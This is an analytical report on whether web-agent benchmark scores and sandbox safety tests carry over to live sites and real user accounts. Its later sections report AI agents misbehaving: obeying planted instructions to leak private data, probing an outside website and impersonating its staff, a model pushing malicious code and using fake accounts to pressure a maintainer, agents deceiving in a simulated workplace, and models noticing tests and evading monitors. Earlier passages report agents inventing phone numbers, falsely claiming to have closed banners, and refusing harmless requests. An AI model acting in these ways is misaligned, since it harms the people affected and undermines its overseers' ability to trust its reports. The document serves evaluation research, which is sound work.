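### Does ClawBench show that sandbox success doesn't transfer?

Zhang and colleagues note that the same models score far higher on WebArena and OSWorld than on ClawBench, and conclude that strong performance on existing benchmarks doesn't transfer to it. But the benchmarks differ in their tasks, sites, harness and scoring, so the gap in scores doesn't measure how much harder a live site is than a copy. Measuring that would require running the same tasks on copies of ClawBench's sites.

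The harness alone makes a large difference. The original tests used one called OpenClaw. By late May 2026, Zhang and colleagues had published results for the same 153 tasks in another harness, Hermes, judged by the same criteria:

| Model | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not listed | 61.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 56.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | 30.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | 25.5% |

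Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained almost 24 points, and GPT-5.4 completed nearly four times as many tasks. The sites are unlikely to have all become so much easier between the two sets of runs, though they may have changed. The project's description still gave 33.3% as the highest score, although its table contained the newer results, so people may keep citing the lower figure.

In Hermes, Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better on these live sites than in MyPCBench's copied apps, where it fully solved between 55% and 58% of the tasks. These scores don't establish that live sites are easier or that sandbox success transfers perfectly, because the two benchmarks also have different tasks and harnesses.

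GPT-5.4's original score is especially weak evidence of how it performs on live sites. In the OpenClaw tests, its median run made four tool calls and sent no web requests, so the browser never loaded a page in at least half of its runs. The model ended 85 of the 153 runs itself. Zhang and colleagues report that agents sometimes refused harmless requests because of their safety policies, which may explain some of these early exits. Refusals matter to the user, but they aren't evidence that the agent couldn't operate the site.

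There is also a problem with how the judge scored this model. Zhang and colleagues had people review the same runs, and report that the judge agreed with them on 84.97% of GPT-5.4's tasks. That sounds reasonably high, but almost all the runs were failures, which are easy to agree on. If the judge passed $a$ runs, the people passed $b$, and they disagreed about $d$, the number that both passed is

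$$x = \frac{a + b - d}{2}$$

For GPT-5.4, the published percentages correspond to 10 passes by the judge, 13 by the people and 23 disagreements, so the judge and the people didn't agree on a single success. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures are 51, 53 and 10, which gives 47 shared successes. Sonnet's score is therefore much more trustworthy than GPT-5.4's.

The recorded requests can't settle most of these disagreements. The interceptor blocked a final request in 111 of the 1,224 runs by all eight models, while the judge passed 215 runs. At least 104 passes therefore rest on the judge's reading of the recordings, with no blocked request to confirm them. In one run that the judge passed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented a phone number for a charity's form.

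Zhang and colleagues also argue that agents hesitate at the last step. Their main example is a purchase task on Soko Glam, a cosmetics shop. Claude Sonnet 4.6 put the right two products in the basket, went to the checkout and was typing the street address when the recording stopped. They call this a failure to commit to the purchase.

Their own data suggest a different explanation. As the agent filled in the form, the shop's page sent an early version of the order with several fields blank, which matched the interceptor's description. A match ends the run, so the test software probably cut the agent off while it was still typing. This can't be the usual reason for stopping early, since the interceptor was triggered in only 9% of all runs. But it shows that a method for preventing real purchases can cause failures that look like the agent's fault.

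ClawBench's low scores are still informative. The bot checks, abandoned forms and wrong products were real failures on real sites, and most sandboxes would have missed the bot checks. But the results show only that a high score on OSWorld or WebArena didn't guarantee that an agent could order a meal or apply for a job in a different harness in early 2026.

### Newer results

ClawBench now has a second set of 130 tasks on 63 sites. According to Zhang and colleagues, an agent must send a final request that matches the expected one, and a language model then checks whether the request's contents fulfil the user's instructions. This fixes one weakness of the original scoring, which let an agent pass without sending the request.

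The best result published by late May 2026 came from Claude Opus 4.7 in Hermes, which sent a matching request in 54.6% of the tasks. It completed 44.6% under a lenient rule, which accepts the request's contents unless they contradict the instructions, and 24.6% under a strict rule, which treats anything ambiguous as wrong. GPT-5.5 scored 35.4% under the lenient rule and 18.5% under the strict one.

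The strict score probably counts some successful orders as failures, because the final request to a shop may contain only a basket number and not the product names. The lenient score can count failed orders as successes. For example, an agent that forgot the delivery note could still pass if the request doesn't include the note. The true success rate may well lie between the two scores.

The early leaderboard also seems to have contained a labelling error. In May, Zhang and colleagues reported 48.5% matching requests and a final score of 18.5% for GLM-5.1 in Hermes, but their leaderboard listed the same figures for a different model in OpenClaw. A later table gives GLM-5.1 a score of 34.6% (45 tasks) in Hermes under the lenient rule and zero in OpenClaw. A technical fault is a more likely explanation for the zero than an inability to use websites.

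Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are much weaker than the models that scored 98% in the Office test, so the two results don't show how much harder it is to place an order than to edit a spreadsheet. Running Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra on ClawBench would give a better comparison, especially if the evaluators logged the agent in beforehand on half of the runs. The difference between the two halves would show how much of the remaining difficulty comes from opening an account rather than using one.

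## Observations of agents in real use

Bot detection stopped some ClawBench runs, but too few to estimate how often it would stop a user's agent. Larger counts exist, but they differ widely.

### How often sites turn agents away

*WebHarbor* reports that bot detection blocked about 38% of the live tasks in Online-Mind2Web, or roughly 114 of the 300. *Back to Basics* removed only nine sites from the same benchmark, which accounted for 20 tasks, or about 7%.

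Suppose an agent would complete 80% of the tasks if every site let it in, and the blocked tasks are no easier or harder than the rest. If sites block a share $b$ of the tasks, its live success rate is $(1-b) \times 80\%$, which is about 50% at the higher blocking rate and 75% at the lower one. Two evaluators testing the same agent could therefore report different gaps between sandbox and live sites, one of 30 points and the other of 5.

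Both counts may be accurate, but neither is a good estimate for a logged-in user. Sites assess each visit using signals such as its network and country, the type of browser, and whether that browser has visited before. Evaluators often run many fresh browsers from a data centre, which closely resembles the traffic that site operators try to block. A user's own browser on a home connection looks different, so sites may block it less often, although they may guard account and payment pages more closely than public ones.

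*WebHarbor* found that 22% of WebVoyager tasks were out of date. Evaluators can rewrite those tasks, so this is a separate problem from sites blocking agents, which evaluators can't control.

*Get In, Decide, Prove*, a study by the company Evolutionairy AI, tested access to 555 sites whose owners are clients of two payment processors. It used two automated visitors that openly identified themselves, a program that fetches pages and a browser running without a visible window. At 105 sites (18.9%), neither could read the home page. The rate was 8% for sports and venue sites, 29% for retail sites and 43% for the 35 travel sites. Agent benchmarks often cover shopping and travel, so live tests may meet more blocking than they would on a random selection of sites.

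The study also defines a third kind of visitor, an AI assistant working in a person's own browser while that person approves each step. This is the closest to an agent in a user's session, but it is too slow for a survey of hundreds of sites, so the 18.9% covers only visitors that announced themselves as automated. Being able to read a site's home page also doesn't guarantee that an agent can check out. Of the four large merchants the study examined in more detail, three refused the announced visitors at the pages showing the actual offers.

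Even an agent that gets into a site may not find the information it needs. One resort's page listed a nightly rate as including a mandatory charge but didn't mention tax, so an agent with a fixed budget couldn't tell whether the stay was affordable. The researchers could work out the full price at only 18 of 330 merchants with online stores.

In most sandbox tasks, an agent that keeps looking will eventually find the answer, but on a real shop's website, the right response may often be to stop and tell the user what is missing.

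### How sites recognise an agent

Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, built a website that records how each visitor's software connects and requests pages, and how the visitor moves the mouse, types, scrolls and clicks. They sent people, traditional crawlers (programs that copy pages in bulk) and six agents to it, including computer-use agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A simple classifier identified every kind of visitor with 100% accuracy and could make a rough guess after three requests.

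The accuracy would probably be lower on a busy commercial site. Kang and colleagues used their own small site with five short exercises, and the classifier only had to choose among kinds of visitor it had been trained on. Real sites also receive people with unusual browsers or habits, and a shop that mistakes them for agents loses customers. *FP-Agent* (2026) studies seven agents that are closer to what people use, including Atlas, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet.

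A site can recognise an agent without blocking it. Kang and colleagues cite earlier work in which only 2% of the 10,000 most popular sites actively blocked AI crawlers. But according to *Get In, Decide, Prove*, one large network now by default blocks bots it classifies as agents from pages with advertisements on sites that are new to the network. An agent's live success rate could therefore fall even if the model and the pages stay the same. Its sandbox score wouldn't change, because replica sites don't check whether a visitor is an agent.

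### When the user agrees and the site refuses

On a live site, the user and the site's owner can disagree about whether an agent is allowed there. This can't happen in a sandbox, where the evaluator plays both roles. REAL, MyPCBench and WebHarbor all contain a copy of Amazon, but Amazon has tried to keep some agents out of its real shop even when customers sent them.

Amazon sued Perplexity over the agent in its Comet browser, which can shop inside a customer's Amazon account. The main dispute was over Perplexity's decision not to have the agent identify itself to Amazon's site. In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she found strong evidence that Perplexity had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, by continuing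 after Amazon told it to stop. An appeals court suspended her order while it considered the case.

That court, the Ninth Circuit, sided with Perplexity on 4 August. Judge Smith's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) cancelled the order because Amazon was unlikely to win under the hacking law. The court reasoned that the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that the decision depends on the facts presented, so an agent that works differently might not get the same result. The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

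*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon then turned to contract law, filing an amended complaint against Perplexity on 21 September. Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent breached the conditions they had accepted. The contract claims against Perplexity were still undecided in late September.

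Each side has a commercial interest in the outcome. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, while Meta says Muse can't see passwords. Amazon also objects that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages, and Perplexity argues Amazon is protecting its advertising business.

The appeals court's ruling doesn't oblige Amazon to allow agents on its site. Muse was presumably as able to use a shopping site after the block as before it, but it could then complete few or no tasks on Amazon. Such a change can't be predicted from a sandbox score. For someone choosing an agent, whether the sites they use will accept it may matter more than a few points on a benchmark.

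### What people ask agents to do

Perplexity's records offer the largest published view of how people use a browser agent. Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025), in *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, took a random sample of 100,000 people who had used Comet's agent between July and October 2025 and classified all of their requests to it. Six categories each accounted for more than 5% of the requests. The last column here is an inference from the descriptions of the categories, not a result of the study:

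| Category | Share of requests | Likely to need an account? |
|---|---|---|
| Courses | 13% | Usually |
| Shopping for goods | 9% | For buying, less often for searching |
| Research | 8% | Often not |
| Editing documents and forms | 8% | Usually |
| Managing accounts | 7% | Yes |
| Social media and messaging | 7% | Usually |

The four categories that usually or always need an account make up 35% of requests, before counting email, calendars or banking. WebVoyager has almost no such tasks, while *WebHarbor* is closer, with a login in about a third of its tasks.

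Real requests also differ from benchmark tasks in subject matter. Help with course exercises was the most common single task, at 9% of requests, but WebArena and OSWorld have no learning platform. People also asked the agent to search for products more often than to buy them, so ClawBench's orders, bookings and applications aren't typical of everyday use either. Mistakes in such tasks can do more harm, however.

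These differences affect the score that a user should expect. If a share $w_k$ of the user's requests belongs to category $k$, and the agent completes a share $s_k$ of that category, its overall success rate is

$$S = \sum_k w_k s_k$$

Suppose an agent completes 90% of look-ups and 50% of account tasks. It would score 76% on a benchmark with 65% look-ups, but would succeed 62% of the time for a user whose requests are 30% look-ups. The difference comes entirely from the mix of tasks. If evaluators published results by category, users could work out the success rate for their own mix.

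A benchmark's coverage also depends on how many sites people use for each kind of task. For music and for videos, the five most popular sites received 97% of the requests, so a few good replicas could cover most of what people do. For account management, the top five received only 28%. A few replicas can't represent that work well, because every bank, school and employer may have its own settings pages.

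The study counts what people asked for, so it provides a lot of evidence about demand but little about whether the agent succeeded. Someone who gave up on booking flights with the agent would gradually disappear from the travel category, even if they still wanted help with travel. Yang and colleagues found that people moved from travel and media towards productivity, learning and careers over time, but this could reflect changing interests as easily as failed tasks.

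The users weren't typical either. On average, people who got Comet in its first week made nine times as many agent requests as those who joined once it was open to everyone. Workers in digital technology made 30% of the requests. Perplexity opened Comet to university students in September, which may help explain the amount of coursework. Five of the six researchers worked for Perplexity, and outsiders can't check the private records. The data are also more than a year old and come from an agent that could work on only one site at a time.

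Evidence from other companies might not fill the gap. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools for agents, notes that most usage research covers US platforms, with little on Chinese ones. It also finds little evidence about which environments agents enter.

### How users judge agents

Two projects let people choose the tasks and then judge the results. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the larger one. A user picks a Windows or Linux computer in the cloud, opens a website or uploads a file if needed, and writes a request. Two anonymous agents attempt it on identical computers. The user watches both recordings, says whether each agent succeeded, and votes for the better one.

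The votes produce Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. If agents $L$ and $R$ have ratings $E_L$ and $E_R$, the predicted chance that users prefer $L$ is

$$P(L \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_R - E_L)/400}}$$

Claude Sonnet 4 came first with a score of 1167, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 1140. A 27-point difference means users would prefer Claude Sonnet 4 about 54% of the time. They would prefer it to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came last with 829, about 87% of the time. Users judged that Claude Sonnet 4 had completed 52.0% of its tasks and Gemini 11.8%.

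Wang and colleagues describe striking reversals between this ranking and those on existing benchmarks. Their own comparison gives a more mixed picture:

| Agent | Users' votes | OSWorld | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 1 | Not listed | Not listed |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Operator | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

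For these five agents, the rank correlation between the votes and OSWorld is 0.9. For the four with results on the live benchmarks, it is only 0.2 with WebVoyager and 0.4 with Online-Mind2Web. The sandbox ranking matched the votes more closely than the live-site rankings did, perhaps because the users' tasks also ran on a virtual desktop. The first column follows the main leaderboard, but the paper's comparison chart swaps UI-TARS and Operator. Using the chart's order would lower the correlation with OSWorld to 0.7.

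The correlation falls from 0.9 to about 0.37 when CoAct-1 is added to the five agents above, in first place on OSWorld. CoAct-1, which writes code as well as using the mouse, scored 60.1% on OSWorld-Verified, the best result at the time, but came fifth among all 12 agents in the users' ranking. Although it received only 110 votes, its result fits Epoch AI's finding that agents can replace much of OSWorld's clicking with scripts. Wang and colleagues found that it did well on technical tasks but often chose the wrong tool on everyday ones.

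The requests also differ from benchmark tasks. They average about 17 words, are more ambiguous than the instructions in OSWorld or WebArena, and more often have no single right answer. Agents that asked the user one or two questions won more often than those that asked none or many, but the agents and tasks also differed, so asking may not have caused the wins. Most sandboxes have no user for an agent to ask.

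People chose their own tasks, but the agents worked on supplied cloud computers rather than the users' own machines, with their years of files and logged-in accounts. Of the 1,058 users, 821 were paid participants, who may have made up requests to finish the job. Wang and colleagues also discarded 1,217 of the 3,418 votes, including those for agents with very low success rates and those on tasks that didn't suit a graphical interface. The votes are therefore better evidence of how the agents rank on such requests than of how often an agent would satisfy a particular user.

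*BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method on live websites. Paid participants in five English-speaking countries submitted tasks that required interaction with a site, and two of five models attempted each task. DeepSeek-R1 came first, even though it was the only model that couldn't see screenshots.

That ranking is weak evidence. Technical problems and invalid responses left only 109 of 213 approved submissions. Five models make ten possible pairs, so each pair was compared about 11 times on average. When new participants judged 25 of the comparisons again, their majority vote matched the original choice 63.2% of the time, but the match rose to 100% when Anupam and colleagues left out ties.

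The participants' comments on individual steps are more informative. They pointed to trouble with CAPTCHAs, pop-up banners and agents that went directly to a web address. In follow-up tests, DeepSeek-R1 consistently told users that it had closed banners it couldn't see. A user who reads only the final message could easily believe it. First-time users may also judge agents generously. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), people trying Operator and Manus often did so even when a task had failed.

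BrowserArena's agents worked in separate automated browsers, not in the participants' own. The Comet study covers real accounts but doesn't measure success, which the two arenas measure only outside people's established accounts. A company that runs a browser agent could measure success in real accounts by asking a random sample of users whether each task had worked, but some users wouldn't notice a mistake until much later.

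### An agent that published an app

Another approach is to follow one agent closely through a single real task. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) call this an open-world evaluation in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, and they started a project named CRUX to run such tests regularly. In the first test, an agent had to write a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The researchers were mainly interested in the publishing process, which involves certificates, forms, a privacy policy and a review by Apple.

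The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, the harness used in ClawBench's original tests. It had its own Mac virtual machine and working Apple developer, GitHub and Gmail accounts. The accounts were set up for the experiment, so they didn't contain anyone's personal history, but the agent's actions had real consequences. In about 45 minutes, it built a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, filled in Apple's forms and submitted the app. Apple approved it ten days later.

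People had to step in five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or a software crash. For example, Apple's system doesn't accept simulated clicks in two-factor authentication windows, and the agent needed the team's approval before releasing the app. The agent caused the fifth intervention when it lost track of where to find login details it had already received. After a reminder, it found a stored key and carried on.

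WebSP-Eval and ClawBench leave out many sites that require a second login step. A person can often complete that step and let the agent do the rest. A benchmark that counted every such interruption as a failure would underestimate how useful the agent could be to someone nearby who can step in, though not to someone who wants to leave it running overnight.

The run cost about $991, excluding eight hours of people's time and about $50 for the initial setup. Only $25 of the total went on building and submitting the app, and the agent spent almost all the rest checking whether Apple had made a decision. Partway through, without being told to, it handed the checks to helper agents and kept shorter notes, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3. Sandbox tasks rarely last long enough for either the expense or the saving to show up.

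The published app's sound switch did nothing, and a picture in its store listing had obvious formatting errors. More seriously, the agent invented a phone number for Apple's review form instead of asking for one. Apple approved the app anyway, so a verifier that checked only whether the app appeared in the store would have recorded a complete success. Kapoor and colleagues had told the agent that they would count avoidable requests for help, and they acknowledge that this may have encouraged it to make up the number.

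One success proves that the task is possible, at least with this preparation and help. It says little about how often the agent would succeed. An agent with only a 10% chance would still succeed at the first attempt one time in ten, and if ten teams each tried such an agent once, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^{10} \approx 65\%$$

Published results would badly mislead readers if only the successful team reported its result. Kapoor and colleagues reduce this problem by describing their plans, recording every intervention and releasing the logs. They also ran two rehearsals to fix faults in the setup, stopping before submission, so the final run shows the agent under favourable conditions. Apple's reviewers raised no substantial objections, so the run does not show how the agent would have handled a rejection.

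The essay version of *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, surveys ten other cases that suggest where such agents struggle. In one, a researcher at Epoch AI asked Claude Code and ChatGPT Atlas to do three pieces of his own work, including moving an article from Google Docs to two websites. The agents repeatedly had trouble with formatting and invented facts. In another, a Claude-based agent ran a small shop in Anthropic's office. A later version reported a profit each week, but journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* still persuaded it to give its products away. None of the sandboxes described earlier includes customers who try to manipulate the agent in this way.

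## Whether safety results from sandboxes carry over to real accounts

Safety tests of web agents mostly check for leaks of private data, obedience to instructions that a stranger has planted in a page, and harmful or irreversible actions. In WebSP-Eval, for example, an agent deactivated an account it should only have signed out of. Evaluators have even more reason to use fabricated data in safety tests than in tests of ability, because a leak during a test with real data would expose someone's private information.

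Testing on live sites also puts outsiders at risk. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents in another organisation's safety evaluation probed Epoch AI's site and impersonated its staff. The agents didn't reach any private data.

### Two tests with invented private data

*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents use private information only when a task requires it. Its 246 tasks run on WebArena-style copies of a forum, a shop and GitLab. For each task, people wrote a short plot and some sensitive but irrelevant facts, such as an illness or a loan, and a language model turned these into a chat or an email thread.

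In one task, the agent had to comment on a proposed code change, using a conversation that also mentioned a colleague's upcoming absence. It approved the change correctly but mentioned the absence in its comment. GPT-4o checked the text of every action for such leaks. Most agents leaked something in 12% to 46% of the tasks.

These figures don't show how often an agent would leak data from a real account. Every task contains an irrelevant secret, and the agent receives the conversation with its instructions instead of finding it in a mailbox. The models tested, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are long out of date. Models seemed better at protecting privacy when Zharmagambetov and colleagues asked them what was appropriate to disclose than when they carried out tasks, and this finding may also hold for newer models.

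Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, studied leaks from one website to another. An origin is the combination of a page's protocol, host name and port number. Browsers normally prevent scripts on one origin's pages from reading data on another's. An agent can accidentally bypass this protection because what it reads on a bank's page stays in its history when it moves on to a forum.

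GPT-5.4 wrote the test pages. Some imitate private services such as banks, email and pharmacies, and others imitate sites where people post or submit text, such as Reddit and Google Forms. The agent first does an ordinary task on a private page, then another on a page where an attacker has planted instructions to reveal the private data. ChatGPT Atlas, running on GPT-5.5, revealed the data in 99 of 150 runs. When Wang and colleagues removed the planted text, they saw no leaks between separate pages.

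They did find leaks without an attacker when a page embedded a private page and the user asked for a summary of everything visible. In that setup, the open-source browser BrowserOS copied private data every time. This result may exaggerate the risk on live sites, since many banks and email services don't let other sites embed their pages.

### The argument that these results may not transfer

Sandbox results can predict how an agent will treat real private data only if the agent treats invented data the same way. One reason it might not is that invented data can look fake, and a model may notice this and act differently.

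Suppose a model suspects a test in a share $a$ of sandbox runs and a share $b$ of real sessions. Let $h_s$ be its rate of harmful actions when it suspects a test, and $h_n$ its rate when it doesn't. If nothing else differs, the error in the sandbox's estimate is

$$H_{\text{sandbox}} - H_{\text{real}} = (a-b)(h_s-h_n)$$

A model's suspicion that it is being tested distorts sandbox safety results only if it affects behaviour and its frequency differs between the sandbox and real accounts. If suspicion is more common in the sandbox, the agent will look too safe there when suspicion makes it more careful, and too reckless when suspicion makes it less careful.

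### Whether invented data look invented

*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) gives some direct evidence from a simulated company's chat workspace, where personal agents divide up tasks for their employees. Two employees privately refuse to work with a colleague who has harassed people, and other agents press these employees' agents to explain the refusal. These agents can't be honest, keep the secret and get their employees the preferred task all at once.

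Some agents noticed flaws in the invented world, and one wrote that an odd detail "might just be a scenario-writing quirk". Of the 90 agents whose reasoning treated the situation as constructed, 58 treated the people, the company or the data as made up. Another 38 agents commented only on how the environment ran, usually because its clock moved forward with each tool call, a clue that more realistic messages wouldn't remove.

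Wang and colleagues' study offers another way to examine the effect of appearance, because they also tested BrowserOS on saved copies of real pages. These are the leak rates when the agent moved from a private page to an imitation or copy of X:

| Private page | GPT-5.4-mini, invented pages | GPT-5.4-mini, saved pages | GPT-5.4, invented pages | GPT-5.4, saved pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 61% | 58% | 27% | 58% |
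| Insurance | 81% | 74% | 46% | 61% |
| Airline | 64% | 59% | 55% | 40% |

The smaller model leaked slightly less on the saved pages. On the same pages, GPT-5.4 leaked email data about twice as often but airline data less often. The kind of page can therefore change leak rates a lot, though not in a consistent direction. The comparison doesn't show that suspicion caused the differences, since the saved pages also have different layouts and more text.

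### Whether models notice

In *Trilemma*, 90 of 350 agents running on open-weight models (26%) voiced suspicion that the situation was a test or a fiction. The rates were 68% and 74% for the two DeepSeek models and between 2% and 18% for the other five models.

Suspicion is also hard to count. An automated judge first flagged 140 agents, but many of the flagged sentences were accurate descriptions of the agents' circumstances, such as a remark that a colleague's messages came from an AI agent. Taraz and colleagues removed these before calculating the 26%.

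A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. For the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) report *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios. In only 2% of runs did Claude Mythos 5 consider in its reasoning that it might be in a test of alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the task was for, it said 45% of the time that it was an alignment test. The question may have prompted some of those answers, so the true rate during the task could be anywhere between 2% and 45%.

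For comparison, OpenAI's September 2026 addendum to the GPT-6 Astra system card, which Järviniemi and colleagues cite, reports that models voiced awareness of a simulation in 0.76% of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. That traffic was real work, so the models were presumably mistaken. The rate could be quite different for agents in personal accounts.

### Whether noticing changes behaviour

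The evidence on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. It also cites work linking voiced awareness of testing with safer behaviour. But in other experiments, the effects of changing a model's awareness varied in size and direction, and in open-weight reasoning models the effect on answers was small at most.

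In *Trilemma*, agents that suspected a test weren't more honest. Among the agents for the two employees with a secret, 34 of the 41 that suspected a test made a false or misleading claim (83%), compared with 66 of the 89 that voiced no suspicion (74%). Most of the gap arose because the DeepSeek models were both more suspicious and more deceptive. Given the sample size, a large effect is unlikely, but a modest one is still possible.

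Even if suspicion caused the whole gap, the test would overstate deception by only about 2.5 percentage points. Of the 140 agents in this position, 29% suspected a test. If 0.76% would do so in real use, the formula gives $(0.29 - 0.0076) \times (0.83 - 0.74) \approx 0.025$. The wording of the instructions had a much larger effect. With no instruction about confidentiality, 71% of the agents revealed that their employee wanted to avoid the colleague. An ordinary instruction reduced this to 29%, and a strong, specific one to 1%. A browser product with a different system prompt could therefore leak much more or much less than the same model did in a benchmark.

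### When the model was told that its target was real

The AISI investigation followed an incident in July 2026. During a cybersecurity test with internet access on and safeguards off, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

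Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated, so it might have stopped if it had known they were real. To test this, Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident with a simulator in place of the internet. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

With more of the additions, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But it continued the attack, or prepared to, in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. A direct instruction not to attack had a much larger effect, although the model still continued in three of 25 runs.

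For Mythos 5 on this task, evidence that the target was real made no measurable difference, which weakens the idea that reckless behaviour in a sandbox is harmless because the model would take more care with real people. But the replay was also a simulation, and the model may not have fully believed the added information. The task was a difficult security challenge, very different from managing somebody's email, and Järviniemi and colleagues don't claim that the result applies to other settings.

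The incident also shows that a model may not treat real data as real. When asked about the maintainer, Mythos 5 often cited ordinary details, such as signs that the person programmed with AI tools, as evidence of a staged test. In 12% of its answers, it cited the 2026 date, although real mailboxes also contain current dates. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

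### Safer or more reckless than it looks

In the 100 scenarios, AISI recorded how often each model tried to deliver harmful code to somebody outside its task. The results for three of the models illustrate different problems of interpretation:

| Model | Attempted delivery | Stated that its tool results were fabricated | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% of runs | Little sign that awareness distorted the result |
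| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% of runs | Might be more careful on the real internet |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% of runs | Voiced more suspicion of an alignment test than Mythos 5, so might be less careful elsewhere |

The models Anthropic released after Mythos 5 behaved much better, but also voiced much more suspicion that the researchers were testing their alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better values and how much from recognising the test. The same uncertainty would apply to a browser agent that leaked nothing in a sandbox.

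A weak agent can also look safe because it doesn't get far enough to do damage. Some ClawBench agents stopped before the final step, and an agent that never reaches the payment page can't pay the wrong person. Suppose 40 of 100 runs reach a point where a leak is possible, and the agent leaks data in 10 of those 40. The overall rate is 10%, but the rate among runs with an opportunity is 25%. The second figure is a better guide to what could happen once the agent becomes more capable. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly gave practical obstacles as their reason for not completing an attack, so they might complete attacks more often where it is easier.

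A sandbox can make an agent look more reckless than it is, even if the model doesn't detect the test, because evaluators fill the sandbox with temptations. *Trilemma* removes most of the easy alternatives, such as handing the task to another colleague, and Taraz and colleagues don't claim that their rates hold elsewhere. Such tests can show that a failure is possible, but not how often an ordinary user would encounter it.

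### Possible remedies

The most direct remedy is to make the data more realistic, and fidelity measures like those in SynAE could help, but there is little evidence so far that this would be enough. In *Trilemma*, the simulated clock was enough for some agents to detect that the environment was artificial, whatever the messages said. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its main replay results because the model recognised the simulation too often, so realism may become harder to achieve as models improve. Evaluators can at least measure the problem by running the same tasks with two versions of the data and comparing both the agent's behaviour and how often it says it suspects a simulation.

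Evaluators can also build or check tests using records of real use. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, used logs from a real coding assistant to check how realistic their tests were. OpenAI has used its internal Codex traffic to forecast misbehaviour. Both examples involve coding, where a company can use its own employees' work. Doing the same for personal accounts would require access to people's messages and purchases, which fabricated data are meant to avoid.

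A developer can instead release an agent in stages, perhaps starting with a few users and low-risk tasks, and monitor what happens. This tests the agent in real accounts, but rare failures need a lot of sessions to show up. If $n$ independent sessions pass without a serious incident, the 95% upper limit on the incident rate is roughly

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 sessions with no recorded incidents, the true incident rate could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 incidents in a million sessions. This estimate assumes that monitoring catches every incident and that later users give the agent similar tasks.

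Evidence on monitoring comes mainly from security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through about 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing and training. The search found the four known cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and no others as serious. This suggests that large-scale searches can find rare events, but they can be too slow to stop an agent from sending a private email. One of the four cases dated from January, and the company identified it only in August, after an earlier search had missed it.

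Monitors that rely on a model's explanation of its own behaviour may also miss problems. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, one of Anthropic's monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's conduct in an earlier incident, because the model's reasoning made the conduct seem acceptable. UK AISI discovered its own incident through unusual data transfers, and its *Incident Report* says staff contained it within about an hour of the discovery. It is therefore worth monitoring an agent's actions as well as its explanations.

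Some protections depend less on whether the model suspects a test. Wang and colleagues added a system to BrowserOS that tracks which site each piece of data came from and asks the user before the agent writes it on another site. The leak rate in their benchmark fell to zero, and tasks took about 2% to 6% longer. The check should work much the same with real data, but only if users read the warnings before approving the transfer.
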